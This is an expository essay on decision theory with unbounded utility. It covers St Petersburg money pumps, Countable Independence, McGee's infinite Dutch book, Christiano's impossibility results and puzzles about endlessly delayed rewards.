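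The argument uses what Beckstead and Thomas call outcome-outcome dominance: if A's outcome would be at least as good as B's whatever happened, then A is at least as good as B. This conflicts with another attractive principle, prospect-outcome dominance: if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both the St Petersburg gamble, then A is better than every possible outcome of B, so by the second principle the gamble would have to be better than itself.

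A reckless theory that keeps transitivity must therefore give up one of the two principles. Beckstead and Thomas find both compelling, especially outcome-outcome dominance, and they count the conflict as a serious objection to recklessness. Giving up prospect-outcome dominance seems the smaller sacrifice, but it has an odd result when an agent chooses between two independent gambles with the same odds. The agent would prefer the first gamble, still unplayed, to any outcome of the second, yet it can't conclude that the first gamble is better.

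### The pump

An exploiter can use this oddity to make someone lose money. Lin holds a St Petersburg ticket, A, and doesn't yet know what it pays. A visitor wants to tell her, and will then offer to swap A for a second ticket, B, if she also pays $100. B has the same odds as A but depends on a different coin.

Suppose A turns out to pay $16. An unplayed ticket is worth more to Lin than $116, so she accepts the exchange. She would also accept if A paid $1,048,576, although B would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving her better off. Since she will accept whatever A pays, listening to the visitor amounts to exchanging A for B minus $100. Before she learns anything, the two tickets are equally good, so this is plainly worse than keeping A. (If Lin did prefer one of the two tickets, the exploiter could start her with that one.)

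In Russell and Isaacs's version, Lin can pay $50 to avoid the meeting. She reasons backwards and sees that she must choose between A minus $50 and B minus $100, so she pays. She could have had A for nothing by listening to the visitor and declining his offer. As in the upfront pump, she pays to keep what she already owns because she knows what she would do later.

Russell and Isaacs also describe a version for an agent that doesn't reason backwards. Lin sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach who will give her ticket B and $100 for ticket A. The journey costs $50, so she expects to gain. But when she arrives, she learns that B's first heads came on the fourth toss, which makes the offer worth only $116. She prefers her unplayed ticket, so she goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid.

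| Way of choosing | Visitor who reveals A | Journey on which Lin learns B |
|---|---|---|
| Following whichever plan looks best at the time | B − $100 | A − $50 |
| Backward induction | A − $50 | A |
| Resolute | A | B + $50 |

The resolute agent does best in both cases. Russell and Isaacs call this "giving up", because Lin would use decision theory once, to choose a plan, and then ignore its recommendations. But Lin loses after at most two choices rather than a long series of trades, and in each case no other plan dominates the one she should have followed.

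### Why a cap stops it

Now suppose both tickets pay nothing unless heads comes up within 200 tosses. Each ticket is then worth $200, and B minus $100 is worth $100. After learning what A pays, Lin exchanges it if it pays $64 or less and keeps it if it pays $128 or more.

She still exchanges A about 98 per cent of the time, for something worth $100. But the payouts she keeps contribute $194 of A's expected value of $200. Listening to the visitor and then choosing is therefore worth about $292 to her, so she has no reason to pay him to stay away.

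A ceiling on utility works in almost the same way. If Lin doesn't care about money beyond 2²⁰⁰ dollars, an unlimited ticket is worth $201 to her, and the largest payout she will exchange is again $64. Extending the tickets to 1,100 tosses raises that payout to $512. With no limit, she will exchange any payout, however large, even though the largest payouts are what make the ticket so valuable.

The visitor must also be able to report a payout of any size. Suppose he can count only to a thousand tosses. If he loses count, Lin knows that A pays more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars, and she keeps it. Otherwise, she exchanges a known sum for B. This plan is better than always keeping A, so she would welcome the visit.

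No real messenger could report arbitrarily large numbers, so nobody is likely to lose money in exactly this way. Russell and Isaacs answer doubts about infinite cases by arguing that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary, since before you look out of a window there is no finite list of what you might see. That seems right, but a glance out of a window gives you only limited detail, while the numbers reported in Lin's pump can be arbitrarily large. The pump is better as a test of her preferences than as a description of a danger she faces.

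### Avoiding information and expecting regret

The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under ideal conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing. Lin pays to avoid free information. Russell and Isaacs think this is a defect even if nobody is trying to exploit her.

They give two further reasons for concern, both from Frank Arntzenius's earlier work. The first is that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. Suppose Lin commits herself to the Long Beach trade before the journey. She gives up A for B and $100, which is a good deal even after paying for the ride. But she knows she will wish she had kept A as soon as she hears what B pays.

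The second concerns advice. Suppose a friend with Lin's preferences and opinions has seen B's result but may not reveal it. Lin already knows that the friend will advise her to keep A whatever the result. By her own standards, she does better to ignore this advice and commit to the trade, even though it would usually make sense to follow someone who shares all her aims and knows more than she does.

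### Two tickets to paradise

Lin's tickets are independent, so she learns nothing about one from the result of the other. In a related puzzle, the values of the two tickets are linked. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) call this puzzle "Two tickets to paradise" in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, and base it on the philosopher John Broome's version of the two-envelope paradox.

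Bill Gates, who in the story values every dollar equally, buys ticket A in a lottery. The ticket will be worth $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32, $4 with probability 21/128, and so on. After $2, each possible value is twice the previous one and 3/4 as likely, so it adds one and a half times as much to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

Before the draw, the organisers offer him ticket B in exchange for A and one cent. If A is worth $1, B will be worth $2. Otherwise, B will be worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. If A is worth x dollars, where x is more than 1, B's expected value is

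3/7 × 2x + 4/7 × x/2 = 8x/7

So B is worth more on average whatever A's value is. The smallest expected gain, when A is worth $2, is about 29 cents, much more than the fee. Bill makes the exchange. The organisers then offer him a special ticket in exchange for B and another cent. This ticket is related to B exactly as B was related to A. He accepts again, and they hand him ticket A, so he has paid two cents to get back the ticket he started with.

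The organisers have not lied to him. The two tickets are perfectly symmetrical, as the joint probabilities show:

| Values of the tickets | Chance that A is the smaller | Chance that A is the larger |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| $2 and $4 | 3/32 | 3/32 |
| $4 and $8 | 9/128 | 9/128 |
| $8 and $16 | 27/512 | 27/512 |

Someone who looked only at this table would pay nothing to swap one ticket for the other. Bill pays because he considers A's possible values one at a time, finds that B is better in every case, and concludes that B is better overall. If he started from B's possible values instead, he would conclude that A is better.

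This reasoning also fails if the payoffs are capped. If no ticket could be worth more than $1,024, someone holding a ticket worth that much would know that the other was worth $512 and would refuse to swap. The possible loss from swapping in that case exactly balances the expected gains in all the others.

### Forgetting the first ticket

One could blame Bill for comparing two prospects with infinite expectations. Arntzenius and his colleagues answer this with a two-round version in which the player knows the value of one ticket at each choice, so the expected gain is always finite. The organisers have already held the draw in secret.

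1. The player learns what A is worth and may pay one cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. If this is negative, the player loses the difference.
2. The organisers erase the player's memory of A's value, but not of the earlier choice. The player then learns what B is worth and may pay one cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B.

Suppose A is worth $4 and B is worth $8. In the first round, the player expects to gain about 57 cents by paying. In the second, having forgotten A's value, the player expects to gain about $1.14 by paying again. The second payment reverses the effect of the first, so the player ends up two cents worse off than if they had refused both times.

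Planning to pay only in the first round doesn't help, because in the second round the player will remember the plan but still expect to gain by breaking it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the player has made no irrational choice but suffers from being unable to control a later self. A player who could make a binding commitment should commit at the start to refusing both times.

The pump depends on erasing the player's memory, since a player who remembered A's value would know in the second round exactly what they would get by paying. A guaranteed loss also requires that the tickets have no highest possible value. If they had one, a player who learned that a ticket had this value would refuse to pay, and so would not always pay twice.

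Two friends who share their winnings can replace the forgetful player. The organisers put them in separate rooms, tell one what A is worth and the other what B is worth, and offer each the corresponding choice. Each expects to gain by paying, but together they lose two cents. Even if they agree beforehand, without revealing the values, that neither will pay, each still has a reason to break the agreement. Unlike the married couple in Rabinowicz's example, the friends want exactly the same thing and differ only in what they know.

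### From finitely many outcomes to infinitely many

Both puzzles depend on how an agent's preferences in each possible case relate to its overall preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle says that an agent should prefer B to A if it would prefer B to A whether or not some event happens. Applying the principle repeatedly extends it to any finite number of cases.

Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle extends it to an infinite list of cases, each with a probability above zero. If B is at least as good as A in every case, then B is at least as good overall, and if B is better in at least one of them, it is better overall. Lin can't satisfy this, because she prefers B given any amount that A might pay, and prefers A given any amount that B might pay. By the principle, she should therefore prefer B to A and also A to B.

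This explains how unbounded utility can be compatible with expected utility theory in one setting but not in another. The conditions Gustafsson defends concern prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and an agent with unbounded utility can satisfy all of these conditions. The conflict arises if Independence also covers mixtures of infinitely many prospects, as Countable Independence does. Countable Independence requires that replacing each part of a mixture with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, and that replacing a part with something better makes the whole better.

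A St Petersburg ticket X breaks this rule. X is a mixture of its possible payouts, but it is also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of infinitely many copies of X, since whichever copy the agent gets is just X. Each copy is better than the payout it replaces, so the rule implies that X is better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas note that the economist Peter Hammond used similar dominance principles in 1998 to rule out unbounded utility functions.

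### Christiano's impossibility results

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives a proof that assumes neither a utility function nor transitivity, nor even that the agent can compare every pair of prospects. It requires only a baseline outcome z and an endless series of outcomes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The first is better than the baseline, and each is worse than a coin toss between z and the next one. Now consider a lottery L that gives z with probability 1/2, a₁ with probability 1/4, a₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace each outcome with something better:

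| Outcome in L | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1/2 | Coin toss between z and a₁ |
| a₁ | 1/4 | Coin toss between z and a₂ |
| a₂ | 1/8 | Coin toss between z and a₃ |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so if dominance applies to infinite mixtures, the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives z with probability 1/2, because every coin toss does. It gives a₁ half as often as L gives z, so with probability 1/4, and a₂ half as often as L gives a₁, so with probability 1/8, and so on. The new lottery is therefore L itself, which would have to be better than itself.

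Christiano's second result concerns agents for whom outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has outcomes with utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives

0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + …

If we group the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every group is negative, so the lottery seems worse than getting 0 for sure. But if we leave the first term alone and pair the rest in order, every group is positive, so the lottery seems better than 0. To avoid the contradiction, the agent must deny that a mixture of lotteries is better than an outcome whenever every lottery in the mixture is better than that outcome. That principle is harder to give up than the dominance principle in the first result.

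The easiest solution is to reject unbounded utility, but Christiano points out that people may have preferences that require it. He considers treating infinitely good prospects as incomparable, but an agent that did this would not consider it an improvement to get an extra dollar in every outcome, or to double the probability of every good outcome. He thinks someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities and look for another way to compare uncertain situations.

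Several readers suggested a less drastic solution: restrict the lotteries instead of the utilities. An agent could have unbounded utility and still assign extreme outcomes such low probabilities that every expected utility was finite. Any finite mixture of permitted lotteries would also be permitted, but some infinite mixtures would not. This blocks both proofs, since the lotteries they use would be excluded.

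But the restriction may be hard to justify. One reader argued that an agent with a computable, unbounded utility function will run into trouble if it gives every computable hypothesis some weight according to its simplicity. A short program can describe a St Petersburg gamble, so the agent must give that gamble a non-negligible probability. Christiano thinks our actual uncertainty about how many happy people there might be already resembles the gamble. A defender of the restriction can answer that simplicity is not the only guide to probability, and that very large prizes might deserve lower probabilities than their short descriptions suggest.

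### A limit that allows infinite value

Russell and Isaacs agree that the St Petersburg preferences are suspect, but they don't conclude that utility must be bounded. They point out that a familiar argument against infinite utility applies only to theories with a single infinite value. Such a theory treats a small chance of something infinitely good as no worse than getting it for certain, whereas a theory that distinguishes between infinite values can rank the certain outcome higher.

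Their own condition, Limitedness, compares prospects with a baseline. Suppose someone is at home and could go to the park or the aquarium. The aquarium is at least twice as good as the park, relative to staying at home, if a coin toss between the aquarium and home is at least as good as the park for sure. Limitedness forbids an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. This rules out Lin's preferences, because to her $4 is twice as good as $2, $8 is twice as good as $4, and so on without end.

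But Limitedness allows one thing to be infinitely better than another. For Maggie, any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, is worth more than a certain trip to the park. She compares two prospects by their chances of the aquarium and considers the park only if those chances are equal. No real-valued utility function, bounded or unbounded, can represent her preferences. They still satisfy Limitedness, because with only three outcomes she soon runs out of ways to double the value of a prospect.

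Maggie violates continuity, because any extra chance of the aquarium, however small, settles a comparison for her. If an agent also satisfies continuity, Limitedness amounts to an ordinary bound. Russell and Isaacs see no reason for rationality to require continuity, which they regard as a convenience for mathematicians. On this point they are close to Lehmann, who thinks a long and happy life could have infinite utility.

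But an endless series of outcomes, each infinitely better than the last, would also breach Limitedness. The opposite order is allowed. Someone may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on for ever, but may not care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the previous day's. Russell and Isaacs find this surprising and don't try to defend it by intuition, but they accept it because it follows from Countable Independence.

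They prove that, for agents with transitive and complete preferences, the following are equivalent:

- satisfying Countable Independence;
- being able to match every prospect with a possible outcome of equal value, after adding new outcomes if necessary;
- satisfying Limitedness and the ordinary form of Independence;
- having preferences that sequences of bounded utilities can represent, where the agent compares the first number in each sequence and moves to the next only to break a tie.

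The theorem connects Lin's inability to name a fair price with her losses. Any agent that can put a fair value, in this extended sense, on every prospect also satisfies the principle Lin violated, and violating it made her vulnerable to the pump.

### Methuselah and the case for unbounded utility

Arntzenius and colleagues think that banning unbounded utility would rule out people who seem perfectly reasonable. In their example, Methuselah says that for any probability above zero, however small, there is some number of extra years such that he would prefer that chance of living them to a dollar for sure. If p is the probability and U(n) is the utility of n extra years, then for every p there must be an n with

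p × U(n) > U($1)

and so U(n) must exceed U($1)/p. As p gets closer to zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, so Methuselah's utility can have no upper bound.

This example is more appealing than the devil's tickets because Methuselah risks only a dollar. But its appeal may depend on the stake being so small. Perhaps he thinks even one more year of life is infinitely better than a dollar. Then his preferences could satisfy Limitedness, like Maggie's. Russell and Isaacs therefore assume that no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. It follows that he must also be willing to exchange any finite lifespan for a suitable St Petersburg ticket that pays in years, and he faces all of Lin's problems.

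The philosopher Vann McGee objects to bounded utility for a different reason. If each extra year adds less utility than the last, there must be some date so far in the future that a person would give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a chocolate bar today. McGee finds it implausible that rationality requires this. His argument assumes that the chocolate bar adds the same amount of utility however long and happy the person's life will be, but the preference seems strange even so. Russell and Isaacs agree that it is strange, but Methuselah's preferences seem fine to them, and they admit that they don't know what to think. They are moved even more by versions of these examples in which the payoff is the number of people saved from harm.

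Someone who sides with Methuselah has to respond to the pump. One reply is that Lin is right to pay the visitor to stay away. She can't stop herself from accepting his offer later, so she avoids the information that would tempt her, much as Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. This fits what Arntzenius and colleagues conclude about the forgetful player.

Russell and Isaacs answer that the same excuse would work for agents who violate the ordinary Sure Thing Principle, which concerns finitely many cases. Those agents also pay to avoid information and choose dominated plans. Anyone who uses such losses to defend expected utility theory can't dismiss Lin's losses. This seems a strong reply to anyone who follows Gustafsson in using money pumps to establish Independence. It has much less force against someone who accepts Independence for other reasons, or who never thought exploitability was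 a sign of irrationality.

The other reply is to accept that some dominance principles fail for infinite prospects. A prospect with finitely many possible outcomes has a best one and can't be better than that outcome. This may be why it seems obvious that anything better than every outcome must be better than the prospect. A St Petersburg ticket has no best outcome, so the defender of unbounded utility can say that the principle was never meant for such cases. Lin's tickets A and B are then equally good before the draw, even though she would exchange either one for the other as soon as she knew what it paid.

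The defender can't, however, confine this exception to a strange lottery. If an agent with unbounded utility thinks there is any chance of coming across a St Petersburg gamble whatever it does, then each of its options has infinite expected utility. It can't decide whether to prefer a good dinner to a bad one just by comparing expected utilities. It can still use outcome-outcome dominance to judge the good dinner better if everything else would turn out the same. But it needs a further rule for choices in which each option does better in some circumstances.

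## McGee's infinite series of favourable bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999) that an agent with unbounded utility can lose as surely as Lin and Bill did without St Petersburg gambles like their tickets, for which no finite sum is a fair price. McGee uses infinitely many bets, each with two payoffs and a finite expected value. Each bet is favourable, but together they form a Dutch book.

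Arntzenius and colleagues retell the puzzle with Bill Gates, who again values every dollar equally. Ivan is about to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss, he offers Bill a series of bets, and Bill can accept or decline each one. An empty cell means that the bet is void.

| | Never tails | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
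| Chance | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | | −$22 | +$45 |

In this infinite series, each loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and each gain is twice the previous gain plus $3. Bet n therefore wins 3(2ⁿ − 1) dollars or loses 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 dollars.

Bill considers the bets one at a time. Bet 1 loses only if the coin never lands tails, which has a probability of zero, so the bet is worth $1.50. In every later bet, a win is half as likely as a loss but more than twice as large. Bet 2, for example, is worth

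¼ × 9 − ½ × 4 = 0.25

or 25 cents. Bet 3 is worth 12.5 cents and, in general, each bet after the first is worth 1/2ⁿ dollars. Bill accepts them all.

Ivan then tells him that they don't need to toss the coin and asks for a dollar. If the first tails came on toss 3, Bill would win $21 on bet 3 and lose $22 on bet 4, and every other bet would be void. He would lose a dollar overall whichever toss first landed tails, because he always loses one dollar more on the next bet than he wins on the current one. If the coin never landed tails, he would lose $1 on bet 1.

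### The shrinking chance of a growing prize

If Bill had taken only the first N bets, their expected values would have added up to

1.5 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ᴺ = 2 − 2⁻ᴺ

This valuation of those N bets is correct. Bill loses $1 if the first tails comes before toss N, because the next bet cancels his win. If it comes on toss N, he keeps his whole win, because he hasn't taken the bet that would cancel it. If it comes later, he neither wins nor loses.

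| Bets taken | Chance of losing $1 | Chance of winning | Amount won | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | $3 | $1.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $9 | $1.75 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/8 | $21 | $1.875 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 1/1,024 | $3,069 | $1.9990 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 1/1,048,576 | $3,145,725 | $1.999999 |

Each extra bet brings the chance of losing $1 closer to certainty. It also halves the chance of winning but slightly more than doubles the prize, so the prize always adds between $1.50 and $3 to the expected value. In any finite series, the prize comes from the last bet, because no later bet cancels that win. The infinite series has no last bet, so every win is cancelled and only the $1 loss remains.

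The expected values of the separate bets therefore add up to $2, while the expected value of the whole package is −$1. To see how the two can differ, multiply each payoff by its probability:

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | … | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1.5 | | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −2 | 2.25 | | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −2.5 | 2.625 | | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −2.75 | 2.8125 | | 0.0625 |
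| Bet 5 | | | | −2.875 | … | 0.03125 |
| Total for the toss | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | … | |

Bill adds up each row and then adds the results, which gives 2. Ivan adds up each column first, which gives −1. With finitely many rows and columns, they would agree. In an infinite table, they are sure to agree if the entries have a finite total when we ignore their minus signs. Here that total is infinite, since the entries approach 3 and −3.

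Ivan's method is the right one for the package, because only one column's outcome will happen and Bill loses $1 whichever it is.

*Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, by Lopez-Wild (2026), describes the same gap in terms of limits. For any run of tosses, Bill's total settles at −$1 after enough bets. But his expected winnings approach $2, so the limit of his expected winnings differs from the expected value of his final total, which is −$1. The dominated convergence theorem rules out this gap if Bill's running totals all stay within fixed bounds.

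Lopez-Wild also gives McGee's bets with different figures. The first wins £3 or loses £1, the second wins £12 or loses £4, and the third wins £32 or loses £12. Each has an expected value of £1, so the first N together have an expected value of £N, but taking all of them still loses £1. Someone who took the first ten would have one chance in 1,024 of winning £11,263 and would otherwise lose £1.

### Why the bets need unbounded utility

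Each loss must be larger than the previous win to guarantee that Bill ends up behind. Each win must be more than twice that loss to make the bet attractive. The wins therefore more than double at every step, and so must the value Bill places on them.

Suppose instead that he doesn't care about winnings above $1,000. He accepts the first eight bets, which give him one chance in 256 of winning $765. Bet 9 would turn that win into a loss of $1, in return for one chance in 512 of $1,533, which is worth no more to him than $1,000. In expectation, the bet costs him $2.99 and brings him $1.95, so he refuses it.

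Whatever payoffs Ivan chooses, he can't make every bet in such a series attractive to an agent with bounded utility. If each additional bet raised the agent's expected utility, then by the convergence theorem the whole series would be worth more than refusing every bet. A sure loss can't be worth more than that, so the agent must find at least one of the bets unfavourable.

The trick doesn't depend on coins. According to Neel Krishnaswami's summary of McGee's result in a blog comment, it works against anyone who has unbounded utility and gives infinitely many possible states of the world a probability above zero. The table shows how to build the bets from a list of these states. Each new bet loses slightly more in one state than the previous bet wins there, but wins enough in the next state to compensate. Because utility is unbounded, a large enough prize always exists, however improbable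 the next state is.

But unbounded payoffs don't always cause trouble. Suppose Ivan offers an infinite series of free tickets, and ticket n pays $1 if the first tails comes on toss n or later. The total payout has no upper limit, but its expected value is $2 by both methods of adding.

Accounts of McGee's conclusion differ. Yudkowsky, the author of the Lifespan Dilemma, reads him as concluding that every rational agent has bounded utility. But Lopez-Wild quotes him as concluding that, with infinitely many bets and unbounded utility, "no rational plan of action is available". This claim is weaker, because an agent could lack a rational plan without having irrational preferences. It also fits better with McGee's doubts about bounded utility.

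### Comparing whole sets of bets

Arntzenius and colleagues think Bill can keep his unbounded utility and still turn down the package. They consider the synchronic version, in which he must decide on all the bets at once. Ivan could argue that, whatever else Bill accepts, Bill does no worse in expectation by also accepting bet 1, so his choice should include it. The same argument applies to every other bet. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows, because Bill is making a single choice among whole sets of bets.

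The inference works when there are finitely many sets of bets to choose from. One of them must then be best, and it must include every favourable bet, because adding a missing one would improve it. But Bill has infinitely many sets to choose from, and none is best. Adding another bet improves any finite set, while accepting every bet is worse than accepting none.

Ivan's premise holds even for someone who has already accepted every bet. By withdrawing from bet 1 alone, Bill would lose $4 if the first toss landed tails and $1 otherwise, for an expected loss of $2.50. Withdrawing from any finite number of bets also makes his position worse, so to escape from the package he has to drop infinitely many bets together rather than one at a time.

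That doesn't always leave him with a set he can evaluate. If he takes only the odd-numbered bets, he wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, loses $10 if it comes on toss 2, wins $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. The expected value would be

½ × 3 − ¼ × 10 + ⅛ × 21 − 1/16 × 46 + …

The running total goes from 1.5 to −1, then to 1.625 and −1.25, and never converges. This set therefore has no expected value, and neither does any other set that includes infinitely many bets and leaves out infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues think there is in general no answer to how such a set compares with the others, and that a theory should not rank sets that we cannot rank by intuition.

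Some of these comparisons still seem easy. The odd-numbered bets together with bet 2 are presumably better than the odd-numbered bets alone, since the only difference is a bet worth 25 cents. But Bill can't tell from this whether to prefer the odd-numbered bets to no bets at all.

In practice, he can ignore all the sets without an expected value. The first ten bets are worth $2 to within a tenth of a cent, and no finite set is worth the full $2. Lopez-Wild's figures make the choice harder, because a hundred bets are worth £100, a thousand are worth £1,000, and no stopping point comes close to being best.

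The reply is convincing as long as Bill makes a single decision. If Ivan makes the offers one after another, the outcome may depend on whether Bill can bind himself to stop.

### Infinitely many bettors

Arntzenius and colleagues also doubt that limiting utility addresses the underlying problem. If Ivan offers each bet to a different person, each person has a favourable bet, but together they are certain to lose a dollar to him.

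The later bettors could still win or lose enormous sums, so Arntzenius and colleagues divide each bet among enough people that nobody can lose more than $1. One person takes bet 1, four share bet 2, ten share bet 3 and twenty-two share bet 4. Each person stands to win more than $2. If the first tails comes on toss 4, the twenty-two people in the fourth group share $45, the forty-six in the fifth group lose $1 each, and Ivan keeps the $1 difference.

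Bounded utility doesn't stop people from accepting these small bets. The expected gain is small, since someone in the fourth group risks $1 to win about $2.05 and is twice as likely to lose as to win. A person who values a second dollar noticeably less than the first might refuse. But Ivan can prevent this by offering $4 for every dollar at risk. The whole bets would then lose $1 or win $4, lose $5 or win $20, lose $21 or win $84, and so on. Ivan would still gain a dollar whatever happened.

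Arntzenius and colleagues explain where the money comes from by comparing the bets to a line of friends numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, and so on up the line. Friend 5, for example, gives away $5 and receives $6. Everyone gains a dollar without risk, because there is no last friend who has to pay without being paid. In a finite line, it would be impossible for everyone to gain this way. The arrangement requires an unlimited supply of dollars, but it doesn't require anyone to have unbounded utility.

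They conclude that the puzzle comes mainly from the way infinite sums behave and has little to do with unbounded utility. This seems right about Ivan's profit, but Bill still differs from the crowd. He accepts a package that is certain to leave him worse off, whereas each person in the crowd takes one good bet and may win it. Someone who chose for the whole crowd and cared only about its total winnings would be in Bill's position, and bounded utility would again protect that person by making some of the bets unattractive.

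### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky agrees with Arntzenius and colleagues but argues in terms of limits. He uses bets with the same payoffs, except that each result comes one toss later, so the combined value of the first N bets approaches 50 cents instead of $2 as N grows. A rational agent accepts the first N bets for every finite N, and McGee assumes that it must then accept all of them. But the value of the whole series is not the limit of the values of its finite parts, so Yudkowsky sees no reason why the rational decision about the whole series should be the limit of the rational decisions about those parts.

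He connects this with a warning from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on probability, that paradoxes of probability usually come from treating an infinite set as given, without saying which finite sets it is the limit of. Suppose someone picks a cell at random from a grid of numbered rows and columns. In a grid with 5 columns and 7 rows, the probability that the column number is lower than the row number is 4/7. In an infinite grid, each row has only finitely many cells where this is true, which suggests a probability of 0, but each column has only finitely many where it is false, which suggests a probability of 1. The probability in a finite grid depends on the grid's shape, so saying only that a grid is infinite doesn't determine the probability.

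Jaynes would therefore have refused to discuss the infinite package. Yudkowsky is more cautious, because he thinks he might live in an infinite universe and face such offers. He would accept some enormous but finite number of bets. No number is best, but he thinks this is no more troubling than the lack of a largest integer.

He illustrates this by replacing the bets with a simpler offer, in which a person names any positive whole number and receives that many dollars. Naming 1 would be a mistake because 2 is better, and naming 2 would be a mistake because 3 is better. By this reasoning every number is a mistake, so a rational person would name none and get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks it would be absurd to infer from this that there must be a limit to how much anyone can care about.

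The comparison shows that the lack of a best option is not enough to discredit unbounded utility, because an agent with bounded utility might also have no best number to name if every extra dollar added a little to its utility. But the simpler offer lacks the most surprising feature of McGee's bets, which is that a package can be worth less than nothing even though every bet in it is favourable whatever else the agent accepts.

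In the comments on *Trust in Bayes*, Krishnaswami argued that expected value is a reliable guide only if the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, and that bounding utility guarantees this. He accused Yudkowsky of defending Bayesian decision theory while refusing to choose by expected utility and treating a Dutch book as rational. Yudkowsky replied that he would not take all the bets. He also objected that bounding utility would give him the wrong values, because it would make him timid.

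The accusation seems too strong, because someone who rejects the package and takes the first thousand bets is still choosing by expected value. But Krishnaswami has identified a real disadvantage of unbounded utility. An agent with bounded utility can take the bets in order, accept each one that raises its expected utility, and be sure that the result is no worse than refusing them all. With unbounded utility, Bill can do the same without making an error at any step and still owe Ivan a dollar.

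## Waiting for a better payoff: choices with no best plan

Bill is ruined by McGee's bets only because he takes infinitely many of them. A person can lose in a similar way without an opponent, by putting off a reward that improves with waiting. Each delay seems worthwhile, but someone who always delays never gets the reward.

In "Trumped", a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Arntzenius and McCarthy, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. If he refuses, he will stay in Purgatory for ever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, as he is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. God repeats this offer every evening and Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

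Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If Donald accepts n deals and then stops, his total is −n + 2n = n, so each extra deal adds 1. If he accepts every deal, he loses 1 a day for ever and never collects his days in Heaven.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will return after a refusal. If God came back after each stay in Heaven, Donald could do well by alternating one day in Hell with two in Heaven for ever. But if he knows that his first refusal will end the offers, he can see by looking ahead that he must stop somewhere, but not where, because stopping one deal later is always better.

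### The wine that keeps improving

The philosopher John Pollock gave a gentler example in 1983. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Alcohol Problem* (2013), a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves for ever. Suppose its owner will live for ever, doesn't mind waiting and gets nothing from an unopened bottle. Whichever day they choose to drink the wine, the next would have been better, but never drinking it is worst of all.

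The owner's preferences are not cyclic, because waiting any finite number of extra days brings a better wine. Only waiting for ever is worse, and no single delay means waiting for ever.

Backward induction doesn't work here because there is no last day to start from. The owner might instead choose today by predicting their later choices. If they expect to drink the wine on some later day, they should wait today. If they expect never to drink it, they should drink it today. But they would have the same reason to drink it tomorrow if they still had it, so they should not have expected to wait for ever. No pattern of choices makes each day's choice the best response to the choices that follow.

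Edward Gracely's 1988 puzzle about a devil's offer adds a penalty for waiting. In Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012), Ms C is in hell and may play a single game of chance. She goes to heaven if she wins and stays in hell for ever if she loses. Her chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow and so on. After a year it is about 0.9973, and waiting another day adds only about 0.000007. But if heaven is infinitely good, even that seems worth one more day of torment.

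The puzzle depends on the stake being infinite. On day n her chance of winning is n/(n + 1), and waiting one more day adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). If winning instead of losing were worth only as much as avoiding a million days of torment, she should play on day 999, because waiting another day would add slightly less than one chance in a million, which is too little to justify another day of torment.

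Arntzenius and colleagues also cite a more realistic variant, Landesman's 1995 puzzle about a charitable trust. Suppose a fund of $1 million grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, and a dollar will always do the same amount of good. The trustees can do about 130 times as much good by waiting a century, but they help nobody if they never spend the money.

### A ceiling without a best day

The wine's value need not grow without limit. Suppose that on day n it is worth

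1 − 1/(n + 1)

It is then worth 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Its value never reaches 1, but each day is better than the last, so there is no best day. Bounded utility therefore doesn't remove the problem, although it limits how much the owner can lose by stopping too early.

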